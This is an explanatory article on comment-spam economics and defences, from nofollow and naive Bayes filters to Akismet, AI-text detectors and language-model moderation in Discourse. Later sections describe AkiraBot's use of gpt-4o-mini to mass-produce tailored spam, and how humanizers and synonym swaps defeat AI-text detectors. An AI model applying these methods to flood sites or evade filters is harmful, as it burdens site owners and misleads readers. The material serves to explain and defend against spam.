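# What comment-spam filtering teaches about policing AI agents online

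## Comment spam, and what AI agents change

Comment spam is the posting of unwanted messages in bulk on other people's websites, usually to gain links, clicks or sales. It appears wherever a site displays what strangers write, including blog comments, forums, guestbooks and wikis. Site owners have fought it since the early 2000s with text filters, puzzles, posting limits and reputation systems. They now also have to deal with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and take their own steps online, such as browsing, posting or buying. Some agents post spam, but others run errands for people a site would be glad to serve, so blocking every program would also turn away some of the site's own customers.

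### From guestbooks to blogs

Spammers started with guestbooks, pages on the early web where visitors left their names and a greeting. They filled these with links to their own sites, and any text around the link was often just "cool page" or "nice website", according to Wikipedia's *Spam in blogs*. In 2003 they moved on to blogs, at first those running Movable Type, a popular blogging program with open comment forms. Jay Allen wrote MT-Blacklist, a free add-on to block the spam, and other blogging programs built in defences. Spammers responded with tools to get past the protections of Movable Type, WordPress and other programs. Because thousands of blogs ran the same software with the same comment form, a script that worked on one blog worked on nearly all of them.

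The link in a spam comment mattered more than the message because Google's PageRank method ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how highly those pages ranked. A link in a blog comment therefore counted as an endorsement from the blog, although the blogger had never given one. In *The scourge of blog spam*, an article for a computer-security magazine, Jessica Baumgart (2007), a blogger since 2003, observed that blogs on highly ranked servers could expect more spam than a personal server with a low ranking. Some readers did click on the links, which also brought in money, but a spam comment could make money even if no person read it, as long as a search engine found it.

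### The spammer's sum

An automated spammer can afford to fail almost every time. As Belam explained in *Why comment spam still exists* (2011), even a very low rate of success is worthwhile, because the work is nearly over once the program is running. A short inequality puts this reasoning in general form. Spam pays while

s × r × v > c

where s is the share of attempts that get through, r is the chance that a published post earns money, v is the sum it then earns, and c is the cost of one attempt.

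Suppose 2% of attempts get through and a published comment is worth one cent on average, for example because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $10. Each attempt brings in an average of 0.02 × $0.01 = $0.0002, so a million attempts produce 20,000 published comments and $200. The spammer profits if those attempts cost less than $200, which is not hard with a script, particularly one running on other people's hijacked computers.

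The numbers are invented, but they show how a better filter can fail to reduce published spam. If a new filter halves s to 1%, a million attempts still earn $100. A spammer whose costs are $20 will carry on, and can double the attempts to two million. The site then ends up with as much published spam as before.

Spam typed by hand costs much more. Someone who earns $2 an hour and posts a comment every minute costs about 3.3 cents per attempt, over three times what a published comment earns in the example. Hand-written spam makes sense only where a link is worth more than usual and is likely to survive. This fits Belam's observation that link-builders traded lists of blogs whose links still counted with search engines, and paid people a pittance to comment there. Some of these comments were crafty, such as those that thanked the blogger for helping the writer "consolidate" some thoughts, so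 that the word would appear near a link to a debt consolidation agency.

Each family of defences works on one or more of the letters.

| Defence | Letter | Effect on the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Link rules such as nofollow, a mark that tells search engines not to count a link | r × v | A published link no longer lifts the spammer's ranking |
| Text filters | s | Fewer comments reach the page |
| CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs | s, c | The program fails, or the spammer pays for a solution |
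| Invisible checks on the browser and its behaviour | s, c | Crude scripts fail, and convincing ones cost more to run |
| Rate limits, and proof of work (a small computation before each request) | c | Each post uses up more addresses, accounts or computing |
| Reputation systems | c, r | A trusted account takes time to build, and readers can bury a post before it earns anything |
| Proof that a person is behind an account | c | Replacing a banned account becomes expensive |
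| Signed identity for agents | s | Borrowed names stop working, and a ban can follow the signer |
| Legal and contractual responsibility | c | Possible penalties add to the cost of an attempt |

### False positives

The inequality leaves out the site's own losses. A false positive is a legitimate visitor or post that a defence wrongly blocks, and every defence produces some. Crude keyword filters have rejected the name of the English town Scunthorpe because it contains an obscene word. Blocking a spammer's internet address can lock out everyone else who uses the same library or café connection, as Baumgart warned. Picture puzzles stop blind people who rely on screen readers. Even human moderators have trouble telling whether a bare list of links is spam or comes from a helpful reader in a hurry.

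Newer systems still make this mistake. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study of bot detection that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% caused by systems wrongly flagging real traffic.

Sites fear false positives because blocking a customer can cost them far more than blocking a spammer costs the spammer. In the example above, a blocked spammer loses a fiftieth of a cent and tries again. A blocked customer may leave for good, and seldom writes in to explain why. If a shop earns an average of $1 from each genuine visit, turning away one real visitor costs it as much as 5,000 blocked attempts cost the spammer. So sites make their defences less strict than they could. Closing the comments altogether would end comment spam, and Baumgart reported that many editors considered it, but for most bloggers the conversation was a large part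 of the reason to blog.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

Security firms used to sort automated traffic into good bots, such as search engine crawlers, and bad ones. Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) adds AI agents as a third category because they carry out tasks on a site for users. Slightly finer categories help in deciding which traffic to admit.

A crawler fetches pages in bulk, to build a search index or collect training text for AI models, and does not post. A user-directed agent does a task that a particular person has just asked for, such as comparing flights or ordering groceries. An autonomous agent runs for long periods and picks its own actions with little supervision. It might run a social media account for months. An abusive bot spams, guesses passwords, tests stolen cards or otherwise harms the sites it visits, and it can be anything from a ten-line script to a very capable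 agent. Abusive bots are defined by what they do, so any kind of agent can become abusive. For example, a person can ask a shopping agent to post fifty fake reviews. Every agent has an operator, the person or company that runs it and could stop it.

The name a visitor gives is weak evidence of what it is. Slobodan Manić, a website consultant, examined one day of AI crawler traffic on his own small podcast site in August 2026 and described it in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026). About half of the roughly 3,000 requests carried the name of the crawler run by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. The most requested paths were files in which developers keep passwords and access keys, and almost none were articles. Manić could not check the source addresses, so impersonation is an inference, but it is a strong one because a web archive has no use for a podcast site's private keys.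 The dashboard of Cloudflare, the network company that carries the site's traffic, counted every request as AI crawler activity. Manić's security log, which records only requests that break a rule, contained none of them.

### What agents change

Bad writing used to give spam away. Belam's list of warning signs included mangled spelling and very short comments such as "great post", and one reader was surprised that spammers didn't find decent English worth their time. But a fluent comment that fitted the article needed a paid human, and the link rarely earned enough to cover the wage. A language model can now write that comment in seconds. If better text raised s from 2% to 50% in the earlier example, the income per attempt would rise from $0.0002 to $0.005, and the spammer could spend up to half a cent on computing for each comment without losing money.

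Agents also use real browsers. Many older scripts sent text straight to the comment form's address without loading the page, sometimes guessing the names of the form's fields. A site could catch them by hiding a one-time code in the form and rejecting any post that lacked it. An agent that opens the page and types into the comment box submits the code just as a person would. Thales reports that modern bots increasingly use valid browser environments and follow the expected steps, so these surface signals no longer reveal a visitor's intent.

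AI agents also make it easier to build up trusted accounts for spam. Some sites have long trusted older accounts more, for instance by letting search engines count their links. Earning that trust by hand is tedious, but an agent can register and make harmless remarks for weeks before advertising, and its operator can run many such accounts at once. Thales' analysts saw related persistence in 2025, in attack campaigns that repeatedly probed different parts of a site until they found a way in.

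The hardest change for sites is that some of this traffic is welcome. A blogger in 2005 could assume that any program filling in the comment form was malicious, and could safely block it. Writing for the security firm HUMAN, Edwards (2026) writes in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* that rapid navigation and automated form-filling, once signs of an attack, are now normal for a shopping agent. In HUMAN's data for 2025, 2.3% of agent activity was on checkout pages. A site that blocks a shopping agent may lose a sale. This matters more for shops than for forums, which can reasonably decide to accept opinions only from people.

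### How much traffic is automated

In the latest broad measurement, bots sent 35.49% of all web requests on Cloudflare's network from July to September 2026. A request is a single call for a page, an image or another file. The figure comes from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics service, as reported in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which puts the share a year earlier at 30.13%. The provisional share for September alone was 36.15%. Part of that rise is doubtful because the share jumped by about two points on 24 September in several unrelated countries at once, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

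Much higher numbers circulate. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans online, and Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gave the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans. That count covers only requests for HTML pages. A person's browser also loads a page's images, scripts and video, while a crawler often takes just the text, so bots make up a larger share of page requests than of all traffic. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, objected that Prince had presented the page figure as a fact about the whole internet. The objection is fair, though the evidence doesn't go as far as showing that he lied. Cloudflare had published both measures in March, when *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) put bots at 30.5% of all traffic and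 more than half of page requests.

Thales puts the bot share for 2025 at 53%, with 40% from bad bots and 13% from benign ones. Its data come from the applications it defends, and TechnologyChecker points out that automated abuse is concentrated there. Cloudflare, Thales and HUMAN all sell tools for controlling bots, which is a reason to look closely at what each counts. For the web as a whole, the better figure is that bots make about a third of requests.

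Agents make up a small and poorly measured part of that third. HUMAN recorded growth of 7,851% in agent traffic over a year, but from a tiny base. According to Weiss, agents that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks accounted for 0.16% of traffic from verified bots (those whose identity Cloudflare has approved) in early 2026. Changes in how bots are labelled can shift traffic shares by much more than that. The program that fetches pages when a user asks Anthropic's Claude for them rose from below 3.11% of verified bot traffic in May to 10.78% in June, probably because Cloudflare had begun to verify it, according to TechnologyChecker.

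All these counts have gaps. An agent that uses an ordinary browser and does not announce itself can pass for a person, and Thales says that its analysis of AI traffic covers only clients that declare themselves or that it can detect. Requests are also a poor measure of people or attention. IBM's *The web’s top user?* quotes IBM researcher Sandi Besen, who notes that one question to a research agent can set off something like 20 searches. The shares have a more basic limit for comment spam, because they count visits, not posts. A crawler that reads a thousand pages and writes nothing adds far more to them than an agent that leaves one advertisement under an article, so nobody can work out from these figures how many of a site's comments come from programs.

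## Taking away the reward for spam

Most defences try to keep spam off the page, but a few leave it there and try to make it unprofitable, by pushing the average income from a published post (r × v in the spammer's sum) below the cost of posting. The best-known attempt began in January 2005, when the three largest search engines backed a way for blogs to stop commenters' links from counting towards search rankings.

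### Nofollow

The tool was an attribute, a short label in a page's HTML code. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) used the example of a comment advertising "discount pharmaceuticals". Blog software would change the start of the commenter's link from `<a href="…">` to `<a href="…" rel="nofollow">`. The link would look and work the same for readers, but Google would give the linked page no credit, however highly the blog ranked. Most bloggers only had to wait for a software update, which would add the label to every link a visitor could create.

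Yahoo promised to recognise the label within weeks, and Microsoft's MSN promised to do so by the time it moved to its own search engine later that year, according to Hicks (2005) in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam*. Six Apart, the company behind Movable Type, was rolling it out to its 6.5 million users, and WordPress, Blogger and the photo site Flickr also signed up. Anil Dash, a vice president at Six Apart, argued that link spam would continue until someone dealt with the economy behind it. Google expected that spammers would no longer benefit from comments. Rosenberg (2005), in *Blows against the spampire*, wrote that they "ought to go away" without that benefit.

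Others expected the spam to continue or even grow. The web designer Eric Meyer (2005), in *More Spam To Follow*, thought nofollow would encourage spammers, because Google had in effect confirmed that comment spam worked. One reader fairly objected that spammers could easily measure that for themselves. Mark Pilgrim, another blogger, had a better reason for doubt. He predicted that spammers would post everywhere anyway, in case they hit an undefended site. Willison (2005) passed on this prediction in *rel="nofollow"* but remained hopeful.

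The sceptics were right that the spam would not stop. *Spam Statistics* (jjwiseman, 2005) counted 81,042 comments that MT-Blacklist had rejected on one blog between 27 November 2004 and 9 March 2005. The average rose 58%, from 650 a day over the first 63 days to 1,027 a day over the other 39. The busier period began about 11 days after Google's announcement. One blog can't show that nofollow caused the rise, and comment spam was growing anyway. In December 2004 it had knocked out servers at blog-hosting companies.

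In January 2019 Google closed comments on its webmaster blog because most were off-topic or spam. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* reports that spammers fill comment sections even where links are marked nofollow or Google's crawler can't see the comments.

That September, Google (2019) changed the label from an instruction to a hint, which its search engine may consider or ignore. It also introduced a separate label, `ugc`, for links in user-generated content such as comments. Google said it made the change because ignoring marked links lost useful information, including the words people use to describe a page and the patterns that reveal artificial linking. It said it would still generally not count these links for ranking, so comment spammers had little to gain from the change.

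### Why the spam kept coming

The invented figures from the spammer's sum help to explain the failure. A million attempts brought in $200 and cost one spammer $20. If a fraction f of blogs adopt nofollow, and a link is worth nothing without search credit, the spammer still makes a profit while

$200 × (1 − f) > $20

which holds until 90% of blogs have adopted it. Now suppose that a tenth of the original income came from readers who clicked. Those readers alone bring in $20, so the spammer at least breaks even with every blog marked, and makes money if a single neglected one is left.

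A spammer could save money by skipping the marked blogs, which would have given the blogs' owners some relief. But crude scripts posted without loading the page, and they would have had to load it to look for the mark, so checking could take more work than posting. Seltzer (2005), in *Can Comment Spam Be Stopped?*, pointed out that email spammers kept writing to dead addresses for much the same reason, since removing the addresses was more trouble than the wasted messages. Belam's link-builders did check, because they paid wages for every comment. So nofollow could push expensive spam elsewhere while leaving cheap spam, which was most of it, in place.

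Nofollow also denied honest commenters credit for their links. Meyer suggested a gentler version that applies nofollow only for a link's first week or two. Spam that the blogger deletes in that time earns no credit, but good comments eventually do. Meyer admitted that this only suits blogs whose owners regularly delete spam, where search spam did the least harm anyway.

People disagreed about how much the clicks mattered. Seltzer thought they had never been the motive, while one of Meyer's commenters argued that many spam sites disappeared too soon to gain search rank, so their owners must have wanted visitors. Neither offered data. Email is a useful comparison because a link in an email earns no search credit, so email spammers had to rely on clicks and sales alone.

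### Two studies of email spam

Kanich and colleagues measured that income in *Spamalytics* (2008). They studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its owners' orders. The orders passed through relay machines, and the researchers ran some of these relays themselves. They rewrote the orders so that the links in the emails led to a copy of an online pharmacy that they had built. The shop looked real but returned an error at the checkout, so nobody paid for anything. Over 26 days the pharmacy campaign produced these results:

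| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 attempted purchases totaled about $2,732, or just under $8 per million emails. Spam-sending services at the time charged roughly $80 per million, ten times as much, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign themselves. The researchers estimated that they had handled only about 1.5% of the network's output, which would put its pharmacy income at around $7,000 a day. An estimate based on 28 attempted purchases is shaky, but it supports Belam's point about low rates of success.

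Levchenko and colleagues looked for the best place to interrupt this business in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010 and visited the sites they led to. For each shop, they traced who had registered the domain name, who hosted the pages and which sales programme it belonged to. They also placed more than a hundred orders, using payment cards from a bank that helped them trace the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

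A spammer who loses a web address can buy another in minutes for a few dollars. A new bank account for card payments takes days or weeks to set up and costs much more, and few banks were willing to take the business. McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when brand owners and card networks pressured those banks, and reported in *Priceless* (2012) that the pressure could seriously disrupt the sellers.

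The lesson is to act where spammers depend on a few suppliers they can't easily replace. Nofollow did this only partly. Three search engines gave out most of the search credit, but they could withhold it from comment spam only if millions of blogs marked their links, and spammers needed only some blogs that didn't. A bank can close a spammer's account without help from email users.

### Ending a cash reward

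A blogger has no influence over a bank in another country. A bug bounty, a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a software security flaw, is easier to shut off because the organisation that receives the reports also pays the reward. curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations, launched its main bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws.

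For years more than 15% of the reports sent to curl described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in confident, machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, announced on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that payments for reports would stop at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for "made up lies".

The early results were hard to interpret, partly because curl had also moved its reports from HackerOne, a bounty platform, to the code-hosting site GitHub. On 4 February, according to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Three weeks later daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) described a large drop, but also the possibility that senders simply hadn't found the new address. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying bounties.

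The reports came back without most of the junk. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem. daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the confirmed share of reports back at about 15% to 16%. But by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In one week in October, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months, and that they were typically accurate.

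Better AI models may explain much of the improvement, since they invent fewer flaws, but Google's experience suggests that the money mattered too. Google was still paying for reports of flaws in its open-source software until 1 October 2026, when it stopped accepting most new reports because reviewers could not keep up. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) says the "vast majority" of the automated reports were invalid. Senders could use the same models for either project, yet the one that paid was still getting invalid reports. The comparison is rough, and paying doesn't always lead to a surge in reports. While curl's reports soared in 2025, other paying projects such as Ruby and Rails saw no real increase.

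The absence of cash plainly didn't hold down the volume of reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes a security vendor's example in which an AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000. A finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. At 9 cents each, one average curl bounty of about $1,150 would have paid for 13,000 findings. Even without a bounty, it can be worth spending 9 cents for the chance of public credit for finding a flaw in famous software.

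Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who has long rewarded readers for finding mistakes in his books, has a similar problem. The usual reward is $2.56 (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026), so few people can be doing it for the money. Even so, Knuth paused his reading of reports sent after 25 November because AI-assisted readers were submitting them faster than he could check them (Knuth, *Moratorium*, 2026). Most of the recent reports listed errors that others had already found.

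Some of curl's review work came from reports it had asked for. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. curl's team confirmed five as security flaws and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found only one completely wrong. People still had to go through all 45, even though no bounty hunter was involved.

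curl has since tried other ways to cope. It refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, and Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Only seven reports arrived in the first week after it reopened, Stenberg (2026) noted, but the October flood followed. Since 26 October curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where more volunteers can help to assess them. This covers most of the work, because over 90% of recent submissions fell below the "high" severity level, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

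Other organisations have reduced the money or redirected it. GitHub cut its public bounties by at least half in July, lowering the top payment from as much as $30,000 to $10,000, and kept a separate tier for invited researchers (Krčmář, 2026, *GitHub snižuje odměny za hlášení chyb*). Google now points bounty hunters to other schemes, including one that pays for patches. Paying for patches may not save much time, because in Stenberg's experience the slow part is working out whether a report is right, and the repair is usually quick.

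### Which rewards a site can remove

Cash is the easiest reward to remove if the site itself pays it, but credit is harder. A confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws. The curl project issues these numbers for its own software, but Stenberg explains that if it refused one for a real but trivial flaw, the finder could appeal and someone else would issue it. curl therefore can't remove the credit for minor findings by ignoring them.

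Search rank still attracts spammers, who took an interest in the relaunched news-sharing site Digg because its links carried weight with Google. A site can mark its links with nofollow, or display web addresses as plain text, which also eliminates most of the clicks. Both steps lower the value of a spam post that gets through, but they are unlikely to reduce the number of attempts much while spammers post without checking how a site treats links.

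A mention in an AI answer is a newer reward for spam and is harder to take away. A chatbot that searches the web before replying may repeat a product recommendation from a forum thread, and nofollow has no effect because the recommendation works without a link. The companies that run these chatbots are best placed to remove this reward, because they decide which sources their systems rely on. A single site can try to keep AI crawlers away from its comments, but that also keeps honest recommendations out of the answers. The spam would probably continue anyway, since spammers who never checked for nofollow have little reason to check for a crawler rule.

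## Filtering by what a comment says

A site that can't take away the reward for spam can still try to keep spam off its pages. The oldest method is to reject comments whose words look like advertising, which lowers s, the share of attempts that get through. Software has to do most of the filtering because spam outnumbers legitimate comments. Kim and Farrell (2012), in *Weblog spam filtering report and associated methodology*, noted that two filtering services for blogs, Akismet and Mollom, classified 83% and 90% of the comments they examined as spam.

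### From forbidden words to probabilities

The first filters compared comments with a list of forbidden words and web addresses. They rejected any comment that contained a match, however innocent the rest of it was. Spammers could evade the list with a small misspelling, so its owner had to keep adding entries.

A naive Bayes filter weighs the words instead. The blogger sorts some old comments into spam and legitimate ones, and the program counts how often each word appears in the two piles. If "casino" appears in 5% of the spam and 0.1% of the legitimate comments, it is 50 times likelier in spam. For a new comment, the program starts with the odds that any comment is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

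odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Suppose 80% of comments on a blog are spam, so the starting odds are 4:1. A new comment contains "casino", which on this blog is 50 times as likely in spam as in a legitimate comment, and "recipe", which is half as likely. The odds that the comment is spam become 4 × 50 × ½ = 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the blog rejects everything above 95%, it would reject this comment.

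The method is "naive" because it treats each word as a separate clue. "Payday" and "loan" usually appear together, so a filter that counts both counts much the same evidence twice. Spammers can also exploit the multiplication by padding an advertisement with innocent words. Three more words like "recipe" would cut the odds of spam from 100:1 to 12.5:1, a probability of about 93%, and the casino comment would appear.

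A fluent spam comment doesn't need padding. If all its words are about as common in spam as in legitimate comments, every ratio is near 1 and the odds stay at 4:1. The filter gives it an 80% chance of being spam, which is below the 95% threshold. The blogger can't solve this by lowering the threshold to 80%, because every legitimate comment in ordinary words has the same score. A flood of spam would cause similar trouble even at the 95% threshold. If 96% of comments were spam, the starting odds would be 24:1, and every comment would start above the threshold before the filter took its words into account.

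### Akismet and the pooling of reports

Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, first tried to stop spam with an add-on that used JavaScript to change the comment form and hide some of its fields, to confuse programs that filled in forms blindly. Spammers downloaded the add-on, took it apart and got past it within hours, according to *Akismet*, a chapter of WordPress's own history.

A trick like this can work well for its inventor but fail once it becomes popular. Suppose defeating it takes $100 worth of a programmer's time, and each published comment earns one cent. If 500 blogs use the trick, a spammer who posts one comment on each earns $5, which doesn't justify the work, but with 100,000 blogs the spammer earns $1,000. Publishing the add-on also gives spammers a copy to practise on.

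Mullenweg's next attempt, Akismet, came out in late 2005. A blog that uses it sends each new comment to Akismet's servers, along with details such as the commenter's name, email address, link and internet address. Akismet compares the comment with the spam in its database and sends back a verdict. When spam gets through, the blogger reports it, and Akismet adds the report to its database to protect every other blog that uses the service. Bloggers can also report legitimate comments that Akismet blocked.

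The Akismet add-on's code is public, but the method for identifying spam stays on the company's servers, where spammers can't read it and the company can change it at any time. This persuaded WordPress to keep shipping Akismet with its software, even though some developers disliked promoting a commercial product. Andrew Nacin, a lead developer, argued that if WordPress recommended five add-ons, spammers would attack the four that couldn't adapt.

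Pooling reports spreads mistakes as well as knowledge. Akismet's *It really is spam* lists flattering comments with links to spam sites, such as "Very interesting… as always!", all of which bloggers had reported to Akismet as legitimate. The links stayed on the blogs, and the wrong reports made the filter a little worse for everyone. Akismet advised clicking on the link to see where it went, because the wording of a compliment doesn't show whether the comment is spam.

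### When every message is different

A pooled filter depends on repetition. If a spammer posts the same text on 20,000 blogs and the first 20 reports are enough to identify it, the service can block nearly all the rest. A spammer can avoid that repetition by using a language model to write a new message for each site.

*AkiraBot*, a 2025 report by the security firm SentinelOne, describes a program that advertised a search-ranking service with messages tailored to each website. 404 Media described the service as a scam costing about $30 a month. The program copied text from the target's website and sent it with a template to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model returned a sales message that briefly described the target's business, as if the sender had looked at the site.

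The program had targeted more than 420,000 websites and got messages through to at least 80,000 of them since September 2024. That is a success rate of 19%, but its logs from January 2025 recorded only 11,000 failures against those 80,000 successes, which would make the rate 88%. Most of the messages went through contact forms and live-chat boxes, so this was very similar to comment spam. Nofollow could not stop it, because the money came from the business owners who read the messages. If one in 10,000 of them paid for one month, each delivered message would earn an average of 0.3 cents.

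Bloggers receive the same kind of text. In *What Is an AI Generated Blog Comment?*, Biddulph (2026) reproduces four comments, all from a blog about blogging, that he believes people wrote with AI. They refer to particular points in his posts, and one praises "Mistake number 5" in a list. Only one contains an advertisement, a link to a directory of entertainment sites among sensible remarks about slow web pages. Little in any of the four would lead a naive Bayes filter to classify it as spam. Biddulph recognises such comments by their stock phrases, such as "the point about", but honest commenters use those phrases too.

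In July 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to post spam replies automatically. Most were posting supposed insights about artificial intelligence to gain followers, so that AI companies would pay them for promotion, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. Some spammers had used Grok, X's own chatbot, to write replies until X blocked that method.

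Bier wrote that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about once every four and a half days. X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, whereas Twitter had once let such problems go on for months. If each of the 40 methods worked for that long, the spammer still had 20 to 30 days of posting. The removal figures come from X itself, and *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) quotes a user who still saw plenty of automated replies. X also made mistakes. It marked one person's account as spam and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review.

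### Detecting AI-written text

An obvious response is to look for signs that a model wrote the comment. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI text to tell the two apart.

The best commercial detectors work well on long passages. The research group Epoch AI tested versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages dated from before 2022, so no chatbot could have written them. To produce the AI text, Epoch gave three leading models either a simple request or five samples of an author's work to imitate.

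| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text from a simple request missed | AI text imitating an author missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | under 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

Most comments are much shorter than 500 words. Free detectors cope badly with this, as Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, showed with texts of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many detectors average a score over all the tokens, and an average of ten scores varies far more than an average of 200, just as ten coin tosses often give 70% heads and 200 almost never do. If the average score for human writing is the same at every length, a threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens has this false-positive rate on texts of n tokens:

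false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average human score and the threshold, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. For a 5% false-positive rate, z is 1.645. If the site sets its threshold on 200-token texts and uses it on 10-token comments, the formula predicts that the site will flag 36% of the human-written ones. Binoculars, a well-known free detector, actually flagged 29%.

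Setting a separate threshold for each text length brought false positives back to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 59% of the AI text at 200 tokens and about 10% at 10 tokens. A flag on a ten-token comment therefore less than doubles the odds that a model wrote it. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict when the text is too short.

Paid detectors may do better here too. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. The study included passages under 50 words. Pangram's error rates on short texts were mostly below 1%, according to The Decoder, but GPTZero and Originality.ai performed poorly on the shortest samples.

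The choice of detector also largely determines which honest writers get flagged. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic papers that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and one older method flagged all of them. Professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 32% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Length can matter just as much. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) found that RADAR, at a setting meant to flag 1% of human documents, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words.

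Evidence of a bias against autistic writers is weaker. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. That detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted.

People who let a model polish their own writing face a greater risk. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked a model to improve the prose in summaries of research papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but after the edits Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. The flags were correct, since a model had edited the text, but a site that treats them as proof of spam would reject people who only wanted help with their English.

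Spammers can easily avoid the flag. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written summaries through a "humanizer", a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detection, and the two detectors then caught no more than 4% of them. Shill and Nandi found that replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of AI text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. Spammers have good reason to pay for a humanizer, while honest commenters probably don't know such tools exist.

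Even a perfect detector would be the wrong filter for most sites, because it would approve an advertisement that a person typed by hand and reject a useful answer that someone drafted with a chatbot. Reddit, for example, tolerates AI-assisted writing. Authorship does matter on a site that exists for people to talk to each other, but the detector can't tell whether a person means what the comment says.

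### Judging purpose and conduct

A moderator can instead ask what a comment is for, whoever wrote it. Biddulph's visitor was recommending an entertainment directory in a discussion of web-page speed. A moderator can see that the link is off-topic without knowing whether a model wrote the sentence around it.

A spammer can easily change the wording of a comment, but still has to lead the reader to whatever makes money. SentinelOne considered AkiraBot's web addresses the easiest thing to block, and listed 34 of them. AkiraBot targeted 420,000 websites, an average of more than 12,000 for each address. A service that pooled reports about links could have recognised most of these messages even though no two were alike. It would have needed frequent updates, because AkiraBot's owner changed addresses often.

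Phone numbers work the same way. The owner of a food forum posted a list of spam threads on the support site for Discourse, a popular program for running forums. Three had different titles about payroll software but gave the same phone number. No single post is proof of a campaign, so a site has to compare posts and accounts to find one.

Filtering by what a comment says is harder when the reward comes later. The accounts that X removed were building an audience to sell, so their replies needed no link. X's rules instead concern how an account posts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February 2026 X stopped programs that use its official interface from replying to a post unless the post's author had mentioned or quoted the program's account. According to Social Media Today, Bier also warned that X would probably suspend any account without a human "tapping on the screen", even if its owner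 was only experimenting. These rules still allow a person to paste in a chatbot's words by hand. They also block harmless agents, so they suit a social network better than a shop.

### Language models as moderators

Checking whether a comment fits the discussion used to require a person. A language model can now do it cheaply, and Discourse has built this into its software. By default, Discourse instructs the model to look for unwanted promotion, unrelated links and replies that ignore the conversation. The model is also told to be especially strict with generic remarks that would fit under any post, and fair to newcomers, non-native speakers and people who mention a product where it is relevant. Signs of automated posting count against a comment, but AI-written prose on its own does not.

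The model needs context to judge a comment, so Discourse also sends it the thread's title, up to 500 characters of the post the comment answers, a description of the site, and the author's account age and number of posts. If the model classifies the comment as spam, Discourse hides it and stops the author from posting until a moderator has reviewed the case.

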